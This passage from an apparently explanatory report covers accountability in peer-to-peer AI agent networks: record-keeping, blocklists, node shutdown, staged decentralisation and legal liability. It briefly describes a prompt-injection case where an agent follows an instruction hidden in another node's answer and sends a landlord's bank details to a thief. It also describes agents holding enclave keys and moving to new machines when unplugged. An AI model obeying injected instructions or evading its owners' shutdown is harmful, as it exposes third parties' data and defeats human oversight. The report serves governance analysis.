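Keeping records reduces A's privacy because E's owner now has A's prompts on disk. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes real-time monitoring as an alternative, in which software checks each request and stores nothing. It catches only problems that the software can detect immediately, and E's owner can turn it off. Deleting records after a week would also protect privacy, but a tenant who discovers a year later that the notice period was wrong would have nothing to show an investigator.

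Nodes can keep a shared blocklist of keys to refuse, much as mail servers share lists of spammers. If A publishes a hostile message signed by F, other nodes can check the signature instead of relying on A's report. But publishing the message may expose part of A's conversation, and the accusation can be unfair. In the earlier example, B signed a reply that contained a command from a hostile web page, so B could be listed even though its owner did nothing wrong. Entries should therefore expire, and owners should be able to appeal.

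Anyone who can create a new key can evade a blocklist, so blocklists work best when new identities are hard to create. Somebody also has to decide who goes on the list. If every node follows the same list, its editor has the same power as an operator who can suspend accounts. If nodes vote on entries, Sybil identities can swing the vote. Owners can avoid both problems by choosing their own lists, but F can still use any node whose owner hasn't chosen a list.

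Every owner can also stop their own node without giving up any privacy. This applies even to agents with cryptocurrency wallets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that operators can still shut down the models or servers these agents depend on. In split inference, one owner can stop the whole model unless another node has the same layers, but in other arrangements each owner stops only one machine. If agents misbehave on 1,000 nodes and 90% of the owners stop their nodes within a day, 100 nodes are still running at the end of it.

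Some owners can't intervene. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions an owner who dies while the agent keeps working. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that keep their own keys inside an enclave, so even the person who launched them can't inspect or control them. These agents can earn money and buy computing power from a network, so if someone unplugs one machine, they might just move to another.

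A partial remedy is to have an agent stop unless its owner renews its permission every week, though the owner can remove this check. Friends could also let one another stop their nodes remotely, but then anyone who stole a key that allows this could shut down the whole group.

Websites and banks can put pressure on the network from outside. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that they could refuse agents without an approved identifier. An agent can evade this rule by using a website as a person would. The rule could also push people back towards the large companies whose agents have approval. A free certification service, like the one Let's Encrypt provides for websites, would reduce that effect.

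Lin and Zhang propose to start with an operator and remove it in stages. They divide its role into four powers, which it gives up one at a time:

1. Independent owners supply the computers, while the operator still does everything else.
2. The operator publishes its accounts in an append-only log that others monitor.
3. Outside auditors judge whether workers cheated.
4. Several operators accept the same receipts and payment rules, so the market can survive if one of them leaves.

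At each stage, the operator is supposed to publish evidence of progress, such as the share of jobs that independent owners handle or how often monitors detect missing records. Users can complain to the operator from the start. But an operator that is making money can delay the next stage indefinitely, and users depend on its honesty until the second and third stages are complete. BeeNet is still at the first stage. The plan also deals mainly with cheating workers, and none of the four powers covers a requester who uses honest workers to write scam letters.

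### Who is answerable for harm

Courts can't hold an agent responsible for its own actions. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), liability usually falls on the people or companies that developed, deployed or operated it. The paper cites a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge declined to dismiss a product-liability suit against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The ruling didn't decide whether the developers were liable. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that under Singapore's framework for agents, launched in January 2026, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

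Both examples concern organisations that provide or use an agent, but a peer-to-peer network divides that role among several people. Suppose A's agent follows an instruction hidden in E's answer and sends the landlord's bank details to a thief. The landlord could try to hold any of four parties responsible.

A's owner ran the agent and gave it permission to send messages, so they are the closest equivalent to an operator. If E's owner planted the instruction, they would clearly be at fault, but the landlord may know only their public key. If E only ran a model as requested, its owner's responsibility is much less certain. In split inference, the owner of the middle layers handled only numbers and probably never saw the text.

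The software's author may have chosen unsafe defaults, such as connecting an agent to a stranger's model without asking. The EU's 2024 product liability directive covers software but exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company pays engineers to work on an open-source program, the two sides in a lawsuit could dispute whether the exemption applies. A model developer that only publishes weights is further removed, because it never sees the conversation. The case against the developer would be stronger if the same defect appeared in every copy of the model.

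*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* discusses the problem of many hands, in which so many participants contribute to an outcome that tracing responsibility to one of them becomes practically impossible. Receipts would help establish which key did what, but connecting the key to a person requires another record. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes splitting the knowledge that links an agent to its operator, so that the operator can stay private and still be answerable. Someone has to hold the parts and decide when to combine them, so a network that does this gives up some of its independence.

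Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates machines in many places, from decentralised training, which has no central coordinator. The same distinction helps to identify who controls an inference network. The landlord would have an obvious party to sue in Darkbloom's central coordinator, but Mesh LLM has no such coordinator.

Methods for detecting illicit training are less useful for these networks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that many existing and proposed rules depend on authorities knowing where large groups of processors are. A network of six laptops that answers questions about leases would be too small for authorities to notice this way.

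*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests giving people who run their own agents an incentive to keep records. A court deciding how liable they are could consider whether they followed standards for identifiers and monitoring. A's owner might then benefit from having saved the sources of each reply and the approvals they gave. That protection would matter because E's owner may be impossible to find, while the landlord has the tenant's name on the lease.
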